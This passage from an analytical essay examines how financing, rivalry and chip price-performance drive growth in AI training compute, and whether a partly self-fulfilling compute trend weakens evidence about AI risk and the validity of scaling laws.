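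Hyperscalers now also use leases, joint ventures and private loans. In many of these arrangements, outside investors own a data centre and a hyperscaler rents it. The lenders expect the rent to repay the debt, so they can treat it mainly as a loan to a very creditworthy tenant. They may therefore finance the growth in compute without examining whether loss will keep falling as a power of compute, the scaling law on which that growth partly rests. They could still lose money if it doesn't, because, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, the value of the buildings and equipment depends on uncertain demand for AI and on rapid technical change.

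Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data centre projects will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The railway and electrification booms were smaller relative to the economy. A 200-megawatt data centre campus costs about $8.2 billion, and about two-thirds of that goes on computing equipment. Chip sellers therefore gain from a belief in scaling whether or not the models that run on their chips ever make a profit.

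Some suppliers help their customers pay. According to Forlini, Broadcom, which designs AI chips, could provide Anthropic with $42 billion in financing for infrastructure in 2026, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. If a supplier lends a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it on the supplier's equipment, the supplier's sales rise by $10 billion. Other investors may take those sales as a sign of strong demand for AI. This loop can continue for a while without any new evidence about how models improve, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from one in which better models attracted the money.

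Anthropic's spending commitments depend heavily on future income. Forlini gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments in the same prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Separate deals with SpaceX and leases on new data centres, together worth up to about $246 billion, could explain the difference. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, from November 2026, gives about $895 billion for a later filing. Even the lowest total is about four times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand, so customers or new investors will have to supply the rest.

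### Revenue and rivalry

Customers already fund a good deal of AI spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. A company in that position has reason to buy more compute whether or not it believes in scaling laws, particularly if it has to turn customers away. But current revenue cannot explain all of the spending. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, and a developer has to pay for that compute before it knows what the resulting models will earn.

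Rivalry gives companies a reason to risk spending heavily on AI. MacKenzie suggests that they keep spending despite diminishing returns because they see AI as a winner-takes-all business, in which even a slightly better model could bring its owner a near-monopoly. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise cites research in which competition for future profits leads to exceptionally large investments under great uncertainty.

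In a simple model, two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on compute. If both spend 1, each has an even chance and an expected profit of 49. But either could raise its expected profit to 81 by spending 9 while the other still spent 1, so neither can safely stay at 1. Once both spend 25, neither has a reason to change its budget. Each still has an even chance, but its expected profit has fallen to 25.

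The companies in this example need only believe that the company with more compute is more likely to win. They do not need a precise scaling law, or even large gains from compute. If they thought that the best researchers decided the outcome, they would compete over salaries instead. Rivalry therefore explains why the companies spend so much, and belief in scaling explains why so much of the money goes to compute. Removing either cause could greatly reduce the spending, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to each.

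Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Faster research would then be another reason to buy more compute, even if a larger training run with today's methods brought only a small improvement. This benefit is much less certain than the one a fitted loss curve predicts, because nobody has a similarly well-tested curve for how much compute speeds up research.

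Size also has some value as publicity. An image that circulated in July 2025 showed the outline of Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had posted it himself, though MacKenzie at first assumed that a critic had made it.

### Forecasts that attract capital

As Barkett (2026) explains in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, sociologists who study expectations argue that developers publicise their forecasts because promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei. Both present artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across many kinds of intellectual work, as the next stage of history, and both imply that the author's company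 is indispensable to reaching it. Barkett considers the similarity significant because the two companies compete and have good reason to sound different.

Comparing two essays can show how developers make their case, but not whether it persuades investors. Barkett acknowledges that the method does not measure how readers respond. Someone who had already decided to invest in OpenAI for its revenue might enjoy Altman's essay without being influenced by it.

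*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI can attract investment for much longer than ordinary product hype, mainly because they are vague. Hype about a product usually ends in disappointment when people try the product, whereas promises about a distant and loosely defined future are hard to check. Belsunces Gonçalves also stresses the role of venture capital, which funds young, unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous returns. The venture capital explanation fits OpenAI's early years better than the current boom, in which large, profitable companies pay for much of the construction.

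A scaling law is almost the opposite of such a promise, because once training ends, a developer can check the forecast of the loss. The two may still support each other. A developer that correctly predicts a model's loss shows that it understands training, and investors may then trust its much vaguer predictions about AGI or profits, for which it has no comparable record. MacKenzie mentions the hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence. Someone with that hope could see every point on the curve as progress towards AGI, although the curve doesn't show where on it AGI would lie.

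Belief in scaling can also affect which alternatives get developed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the focus on adding compute has crowded out other research. If so, scaling may look like the only reliable route to better AI partly because few people have had the money to try others. Neural networks were similarly neglected until suitable chips and large datasets became available. For decades before that, most AI researchers preferred systems that applied explicit rules to human knowledge.

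More careful work sometimes already improves a model more than adding data does. Much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed, finds that training on all of the text produces a much worse model than training on a careful selection. Maltese has only about half a million native speakers, so this is weak evidence about English. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and thinks the overall supply has already peaked.

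### DeepSeek and the share falls of 2026

In January 2025, the success of a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors because DeepSeek had used far fewer resources than its American rivals. If good models were cheap to make, enormous data centres might be unnecessary. MacKenzie considers this the kind of event that could have ended the boom, but it did not. Hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion that year and were on course to spend twice as much in 2026.

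In a February post, Altman treated falling costs as a reason to invest more. He estimated that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Whether this justifies buying more compute depends on how much use grows. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute, developers need twice as much compute as before when people ask for 20 times as many answers, but only half as much when they ask for five times as many.

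Investors have reason to be wary of this argument, because if expensive models show that scale works and cheap models show that demand will grow, no training result could ever be a reason to spend less. But sales can test the claim about demand. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed to about 47 percent, from about 144 percent in the second quarter. Demand for at least one developer's products did grow enormously after the DeepSeek shock, which makes the continued spending look less like blind faith in scaling laws.

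Investors became nervous again in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reports that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These worries concern whether developers can pay for more compute and profit from it, not the scaling law itself.

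Even if investors have lost some confidence, spending in 2027 may not reflect it, because companies have already signed contracts for much of the capacity. Forlini reports that $417 billion of Anthropic's commitments are for compute that becomes available in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting one to 20 years. The filing with the higher total of $895 billion came three days before the fall on 5 November, so it cannot reflect Anthropic's reaction to the fall.

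New contracts for later years would be better evidence of whether belief in scaling laws drives spending. By October, Anthropic had committed $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. If developers stopped adding to such contracts while their latest models still reached the loss the scaling law predicted, the most likely reason would be a shortage of money or customers rather than doubt about the law. If they kept adding to them despite weak sales and expensive credit, belief in scaling or fear of falling behind would be a more convincing explanation.

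## How much of the growth in computing power is a matter of choice

Compute grows when developers spend more, but it would also grow on a constant budget because newer chips do more work for the same money. Belief in scaling laws can influence how much developers spend, but it has much less influence on the growth that would have happened anyway. The share of growth that comes from higher spending is therefore a rough upper limit on how self-fulfilling the compute trend can be.

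### The factors behind a larger training run

The compute used in a training run is a product of four factors:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run × utilisation

Epoch AI fitted a growth trend to each factor in training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, their speed 1.41-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that a run achieves in practice, seems to have grown about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch had estimates for only 22 models. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total growth is proportional to the logarithm of its growth rate. If utilisation is left out, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent.

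Faster chips usually cost more, so speed alone does not measure a chip's price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so its price-performance is about 37 times as high. Total computing power is the number of chips times their speed, but it can also be written as the money spent on chips times their price-performance, which separates the effect of spending from that of technology.

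In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number and speed of chips together grew about 2.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year, for the performance of the leading AI supercomputers. Epoch estimates that the price-performance of the chips customers actually bought grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The value of the chips in a leading run must therefore have grown about 1.6-fold a year.

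| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Money spent on chips | 1.6-fold |
| Price-performance | 1.49-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold |
| Utilisation | 1.1-fold |
| Product of the four | 4.0-fold |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold |

The product is close to the direct measurement, although the estimates cover different periods and some models lack data on some factors.

Lengthening a training run is also a spending decision, since the developer has to rent the chips for longer or give up other uses for them. But run length cannot keep growing at this rate. A developer that starts a very long run commits to its current chips and methods, while a competitor can wait for better ones and still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. To keep compute growing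 at the same rate after that, they would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

### The same budget every year

Suppose that developers had kept their spending, run length and utilisation constant. Compute per run would then have grown only as fast as price-performance. In round figures, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, decisions about spending and use account for the other 3.2-fold. The time it takes to reach ten times the compute is log 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

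- Actual growth: log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years
- Fixed budget: log 10 / log 1.4 ≈ 6.8 years

Epoch's newer figures make the difference somewhat smaller. The last two rows use the ends of its 90 percent confidence interval for price-performance.

| Estimate | Compute growth | Price-performance growth | Growth from decisions | Years to tenfold, actual | Years to tenfold, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
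| Round figures | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Newer figures | 4.17 | 1.49 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Low price-performance | 4.17 | 1.36 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| High price-performance | 4.17 | 1.66 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

With the newer figures, a fixed budget would buy about 11 times as much compute after six years, while compute on the actual trend grows about 5,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, decisions to spend more account for about 72 percent of that growth. This share is an upper limit on the effect of belief in scaling laws, because developers also spend more to serve customers and keep up with rivals.

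### What AI demand does to chips

The fixed-budget calculation assumes that chips would have improved just as quickly if developers had not spent more on AI, which is doubtful. Price-performance grew by 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia designed mainly for AI. With a much smaller AI market, Nvidia would have had less reason to develop them so quickly.

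Nobody has measured how large this effect is. In the study of wartime production, experience accounted for about half of the fall in costs on average. If half of the growth in price-performance depended on rising AI demand, then without that rise a fixed budget would buy only 22 percent more compute each year, and a tenfold increase would take about 11.5 years. Chips are very different from armoured cars, so this calculation only illustrates how much the answer could change.

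Demand also makes chips more expensive. Epoch notes that most spending goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high, and that Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought in late 2025. Part of that difference arises because Epoch bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not on a market price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

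If weaker AI demand halved chip prices, a fixed budget would buy twice as much compute, a one-time gain equal to about 1.7 years of improvement at the recent rate. But weaker demand would likely also slow chip development, and the resulting loss would grow every year. Over a decade, AI demand therefore probably increases what a fixed budget can buy.

Counting arithmetic operations misses some of the improvement. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on how quickly a chip can move data, and chip makers have good reason to increase that speed when customers want to run more agents.

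### Growth without better efficiency

Developers could also have increased compute without better chips, but this would soon have become very expensive. After three years of 4.17-fold annual growth in compute, spending would be 73 times its original level if price-performance stayed the same, compared with 22 times if price-performance improved by 49 percent a year.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) makes this argument in terms of energy. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as the work implied by a model's design, regardless of how the hardware carries it out. The energy needed is that work divided by the efficiency in operations per joule. Better chips, less precise arithmetic, mixture-of-experts designs and software that keeps chips busy all increase efficiency.

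If a developer has the same power supply every year and efficiency doubles β times a year, the total compute it has accumulated after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))

The starting compute, C₀, equals one year's supply at the original efficiency. Without efficiency gains, total compute after ten years is 11 times C₀. If efficiency doubles every two years, it is about 90 times C₀. With the scaling exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses, the part of the loss that compute can remove falls by about 14 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

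Lu compares these doublings to Moore's law, although AI has no agreed rate of doubling. By one estimate, the efficiency of image-recognition methods doubles every 16 months, while the price of running a language model of a given ability fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Lu acknowledges that these figures measure different things. The argument that doublings are required is convincing over the long term, since budgets cannot grow several-fold every year for decades. But developers have so far relied more on larger budgets and longer training runs than on better price-performance.

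### Better methods also need compute

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that new methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of this gain depends on using a lot of compute, which suggests that a developer on a fixed budget would have gained less.

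Researchers measured each gain as a function of compute, f(C). If an old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). They first took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

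Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a gain of 352. At that scale, replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with the 2022 rule added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements added 2.6:

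352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Gundlach and colleagues' more exact total is a 3,360-fold gain. The new design and the new rule account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Less than 88 percent of the gain would disappear on a small budget, because the Transformer is also better than the LSTM at small scales. At 10¹⁶ operations, they put the total gain at about 20-fold, which is 37 percent of the full gain, again on a logarithmic scale. The other 63 percent came from using the methods with more compute.

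Measured progress could be much slower on a fixed budget. Suppose that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the cube root of compute, which roughly fits the reported results. If compute grows 4.17-fold a year, that advantage rises by 61 percent a year even if nobody invents anything new. On a fixed budget, where compute grows 1.49-fold a year, it rises by only 14 percent. A researcher who compared each model with an earlier Transformer instead would find no progress in either case. Estimates of how fast methods improve therefore depend on the old method chosen for comparison.

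The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also put much more effort into scaling Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The new design and the new rule still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent. But they did not test better training data, and their study ends in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily.

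Compute may also affect which methods researchers discover. A method that helps mainly at large scale can show little benefit in a small experiment, so a developer with little compute might abandon it. A fixed compute budget would then delay some discoveries as well as reduce what developers gained from them.

### Longer tasks on less compute

Whitfill and colleagues found that, if methods don't change, AI's time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. The rest of the growth comes from better methods, which in their model also depend on compute.

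OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If slower growth in compute would slow growth in the time horizon proportionally, a budget that bought only 49 percent more compute each year would make the time horizon double about every 21 months instead of every seven. AI would still improve quickly by the standards of most technologies.

Their own forecast assumes a milder slowdown, under which AI can complete month-long tasks four years later at a 50 percent success rate and seven years later at 80 percent. The delay is longer at 80 percent because AI reaches that rate later, so more of the remaining progress takes place after growth in compute has slowed. If each increase in compute also extends the time horizon by less than the last, as some of their data suggest, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent grows from two years to seven.

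Adding researchers to the model changes the result little. With reasonable values for OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. This assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its old rate, which may not hold once AI systems do much of the research.

### Waiting for buildings and power

Developers cannot always get more compute as soon as they decide to pay for it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to increase a developer's compute at different levels of investment.

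| Main requirement | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

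Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time for building it. This slows growth mainly because investors do not want to commit to a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a smaller increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. The longer construction takes, the longer they wait for that information. Epoch calculated that OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing at the same rate, but only around 2035 with the longer lead times.

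Lead times depend partly on decisions. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for several stages at once. Investors who trusted scaling laws enough might also order the next data centre before the previous one had earned anything. Belief in scaling could then speed up construction as well as attract the money for it. Epoch still expected a slowdown, though it acknowledged that the effect might be smaller than its estimate.

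The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have not slowed much so far. Epoch AI assumed, based on OpenAI's spending, that the company's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch's *AI scaling* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Both companies rent most of their compute, so they can grow by taking over capacity that others have already built.

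### Slower growth worldwide

The world as a whole can only get more compute by making more or better chips. Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, but that was an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they were not statistically significant and might reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The figures therefore do not yet show that lead times are holding growth back.

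The worldwide rate is about what spending and price-performance would predict. Capital spending by the largest data centre companies has grown by about 70 percent a year:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

At this rate, the amount of compute added each year grows tenfold in about 2.5 years. If spending stayed constant, that would take 5.8 years. On a logarithmic scale, spending decisions account for a little under 60 percent of the growth, compared with 72 percent for individual training runs. Training runs have grown faster partly because developers have made them longer and given them a larger share of the world's chips.

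OpenAI and Anthropic can keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for a few years. Epoch estimates they used 15 to 20 percent of the working supply at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold every year, even if price-performance kept growing by 49 percent a year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

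Some shortages have already appeared. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When customers already want more than suppliers can deliver, stronger belief in scaling laws may raise prices more than output, at least until new plants open.

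People outside the industry can also limit growth. Uko (2026) reports that local opposition in the United States blocked $68 billion worth of data centre projects in the second quarter of 2026, although total investment continued to rise. Such refusals are choices by voters and local officials, even if developers may see them as external constraints.

Developers also choose how to use the compute they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean propose moving compute from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems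 rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Companies could do this without cancelling any chip orders, so total compute could keep growing while AI progress slowed.

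## Whether a self-fulfilling trend is weaker evidence of risk

Decisions to spend more account for most of the growth in training compute, and developers make those decisions partly because they expect larger models to be better. Some of the same people also forecast very powerful AI soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count leaders of top AI laboratories among those who expect AGI within one to four years. If such systems could do great harm, outsiders will want to check the forecast against something other than the developers' word. The steep growth in compute and capability looks like a suitable check, but a sceptic could argue that it is not:

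1. The trend continues because developers expect it to.
2. Evidence that an expectation has produced does not independently confirm the expectation.
3. So the trend adds little to the developers' own forecasts of dangerous AI.

The sceptic argues only that someone who already knows what developers expect should not become much more confident that AI is risky because the trend has continued, and does not claim that AI is safe.

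### Counting the same evidence twice

We can use Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a probability, to see how large the mistake could be. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

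Take the hypothesis that a model trained with 100 times today's compute could cause a catastrophe. An observer starts at 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. She learns that leading developers, who have seen unpublished results, forecast exactly this. Three years later she sees that they have kept buying compute at the old rate. Suppose that each of these facts, taken alone, is three times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Her conclusion then depends on how the two are connected:

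- If they are independent: 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or 69 percent
- If the purchases merely follow from the forecast: 0.25 × 3 × 1 = 0.75, or 43 percent

In the second calculation, developers who made the forecast would have bought the compute whether or not the forecast was right. An observer who already knows about the forecast therefore learns nothing more from the purchases about whether it was right.

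Many real cases lie in between. The likelihood ratio for the purchases is the chance that developers who made the forecast keep buying if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance that they keep buying if it is false.

| Chance of continued buying if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 3 | 69 percent |
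| 90 percent | 45 percent | 2 | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 1.5 | 53 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 1 | 43 percent |

The forecast could have caused the purchases in every row of the table. The purchases lose all their value as extra evidence only in the last row, where developers would have carried on even if they had been wrong. The sceptic's claim that an expectation cannot produce evidence for itself is therefore too strong. The philosopher David Coady similarly argues in *When experts disagree* that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes add evidence. For example, an investor may back a developer because of its forecast, but only after inspecting its private test results. Her decision depends on the forecast, but it is still some evidence that the results were good.

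Purchases are also informative to someone who has not heard the forecast. Suppose that developers make the forecast 60 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. They keep buying 90 percent of the time if they have made the forecast and 30 percent of the time otherwise. An outsider who sees only the purchases should raise her probability for the hypothesis from 20 to 28 percent, because developers are more likely to keep buying if they have made the forecast. If she then hears the forecast, she should end up at 43 percent, the same as someone who heard it before seeing the purchases.

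Anyone who compares AI forecasts risks counting the same evidence more than once. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But compute-based models use the compute trend as an input, and the experts and traders can see the same trend. If each method alone would double the odds, three independent methods would raise a probability of 20 percent to 67 percent, but three versions of the same evidence would raise it only to 33 percent.

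The methods give different dates, so they are not simply copies of one another. Markets and compute-based models point to the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey in the review has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues also list compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws as inputs with predictive value. The first two overlap heavily because investment pays for the compute, but scaling laws are a different kind of evidence.

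### What developers' expectations can change

Even for compute, the trend continues only partly because developers expect it to. Some of the growth would have happened on a fixed budget because compute got cheaper, and customers' payments fund some of the rest. The capability trend also depends on how much a model improves with more compute, and nobody's expectations can change that.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes this distinction precise with an example about Covid-19. Suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast says that many infections are likely, and that distancing always works. A forecast of many infections then prevents them, while a forecast of few lets the virus spread, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing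 and few with it. The paper calls the target of such a prediction "forecast-invariant", which means that:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Y is the outcome, A is the action people take, and do(F) means publishing the forecast F. A forecast passes this test if publishing it affects the outcome only through the action. In a scaling law, compute is the action and loss is the outcome, so the law passes for a given training method. A projection of the compute trend predicts the action itself, so publishing it may change how much compute people use.

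### Larger runs as tests

The main reply to the sceptic is that belief in a scaling law can lead developers to buy more chips, but it cannot make the loss fall as predicted. Whenever a developer trains a larger model, the loss could turn out higher than the law predicted. A developer that spends $500 million on a larger model because it trusts the law is therefore also testing the law.

The test can be quite severe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the law still holds at ten times the current compute. Suppose also that the run would have a 90 percent chance of landing close to the forecast if the law holds, but only a 20 percent chance if the curve has begun to flatten. A result close to the forecast would raise her confidence in the law from 70 to 91 percent, and a miss would lower it to 23 percent. The developer's optimism may be the only reason the run took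 place, but it does not affect this calculation.

Scaling laws have passed many such tests, including OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the laws have held while model size grew by a factor of a million, but warns that they may break down beyond the compute and data that developers have tried so far. A successful run supports the law up to the scale of that run, and the forecasts that matter most for risk are usually about larger models.

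How severe the test is also depends on what developers do when a run misses the curve. They often repair the run, and they can usually find something to blame. Research on small models shows that such excuses can be reasonable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied why scaling laws had seemed unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. They suspected the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them against larger ones. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy. A clear but imprecise curve appeared with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

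A scaling law of this kind describes the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. One disappointing run cannot strictly refute it, because better settings might exist. A researcher can try hundreds of combinations of settings on a tiny model, but a developer cannot repeat a $500 million run 256 times to look for better ones.

Larger models are easier to tune. In a random search, Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of combinations of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent for one with 134 million. Ten random attempts would include at least one good combination about 56 percent of the time for the smaller model and 96 percent of the time for the larger. If this pattern continues, bad settings become a less convincing explanation for a poor result as models grow. But the largest model in the study had only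 268 million parameters, and leading models are far larger.

Unpublished failures also weaken the test. Suppose five developers each attempt a larger run, with the same chances as before, and publish only if they succeed. If the law holds, at least one success is almost certain. If the curve has flattened, there is still a 67 percent chance that at least one run will land near the forecast by luck. An observer who knows only that somebody succeeded should therefore raise their confidence that the law holds from 70 to 78 percent, rather than to 91. Marin avoids this problem for its own runs by announcing its forecasts before training, so everyone can see which runs failed.

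### From lower loss to dangerous abilities

Even a perfect record of predicting loss would not show whether AI will be dangerous. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law when compute grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls.

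Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable, since a curve that stopped falling would refute it, but uninteresting on its own, because people care about lower loss for the new abilities they think it brings. The strong hypothesis is more important, but they argue that it is unfalsifiable in its current form because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model can do nothing new, a believer can still expect a new ability from the next one.

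The weak hypothesis, that loss follows some power law, is also much harder to refute than a forecast with all its constants fixed in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early experiments in which the power law's exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute in language models, which is outside that range, yet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin count this result as support too. Developers test the more demanding version when they fit a curve to small runs and then forecast a particular loss.

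Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also discuss evidence that some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure them. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. The improvement looks sudden to a researcher who counts only complete answers, but steady to one who counts digits. Counting digits is better for forecasting, but complete success may be what matters for risk. A cyberattack that needs five steps fails if any one of them does, so steady progress on each step could still produce a sudden increase in danger.

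Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a related objection in 2022. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes his earlier warning that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. He also wrote that scaling laws are observations, not universal laws like gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison in late 2024.

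Both laws are empirical, but Moore's law could fail because a chip maker was late or ran out of money, whereas a scaling law fails only if someone uses the compute and does not get the predicted loss. Marcus's broader verdict has held up poorly, because AI systems have improved enormously since February 2025. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at answer time. Marcus could say that this was not the "pure scaling" he had criticised, while his opponents could call it another kind of scaling. Such a dispute is hard to settle when neither side has specified in advance what would count as a failure.

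Several recent studies have tested more directly whether loss predicts abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, performance was erratic, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. Results also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved steadily, while the performance of another group's models went up and down. The groups had used some of the same training data, but their experiments differed in other ways, such as model design and the number of answer choices.

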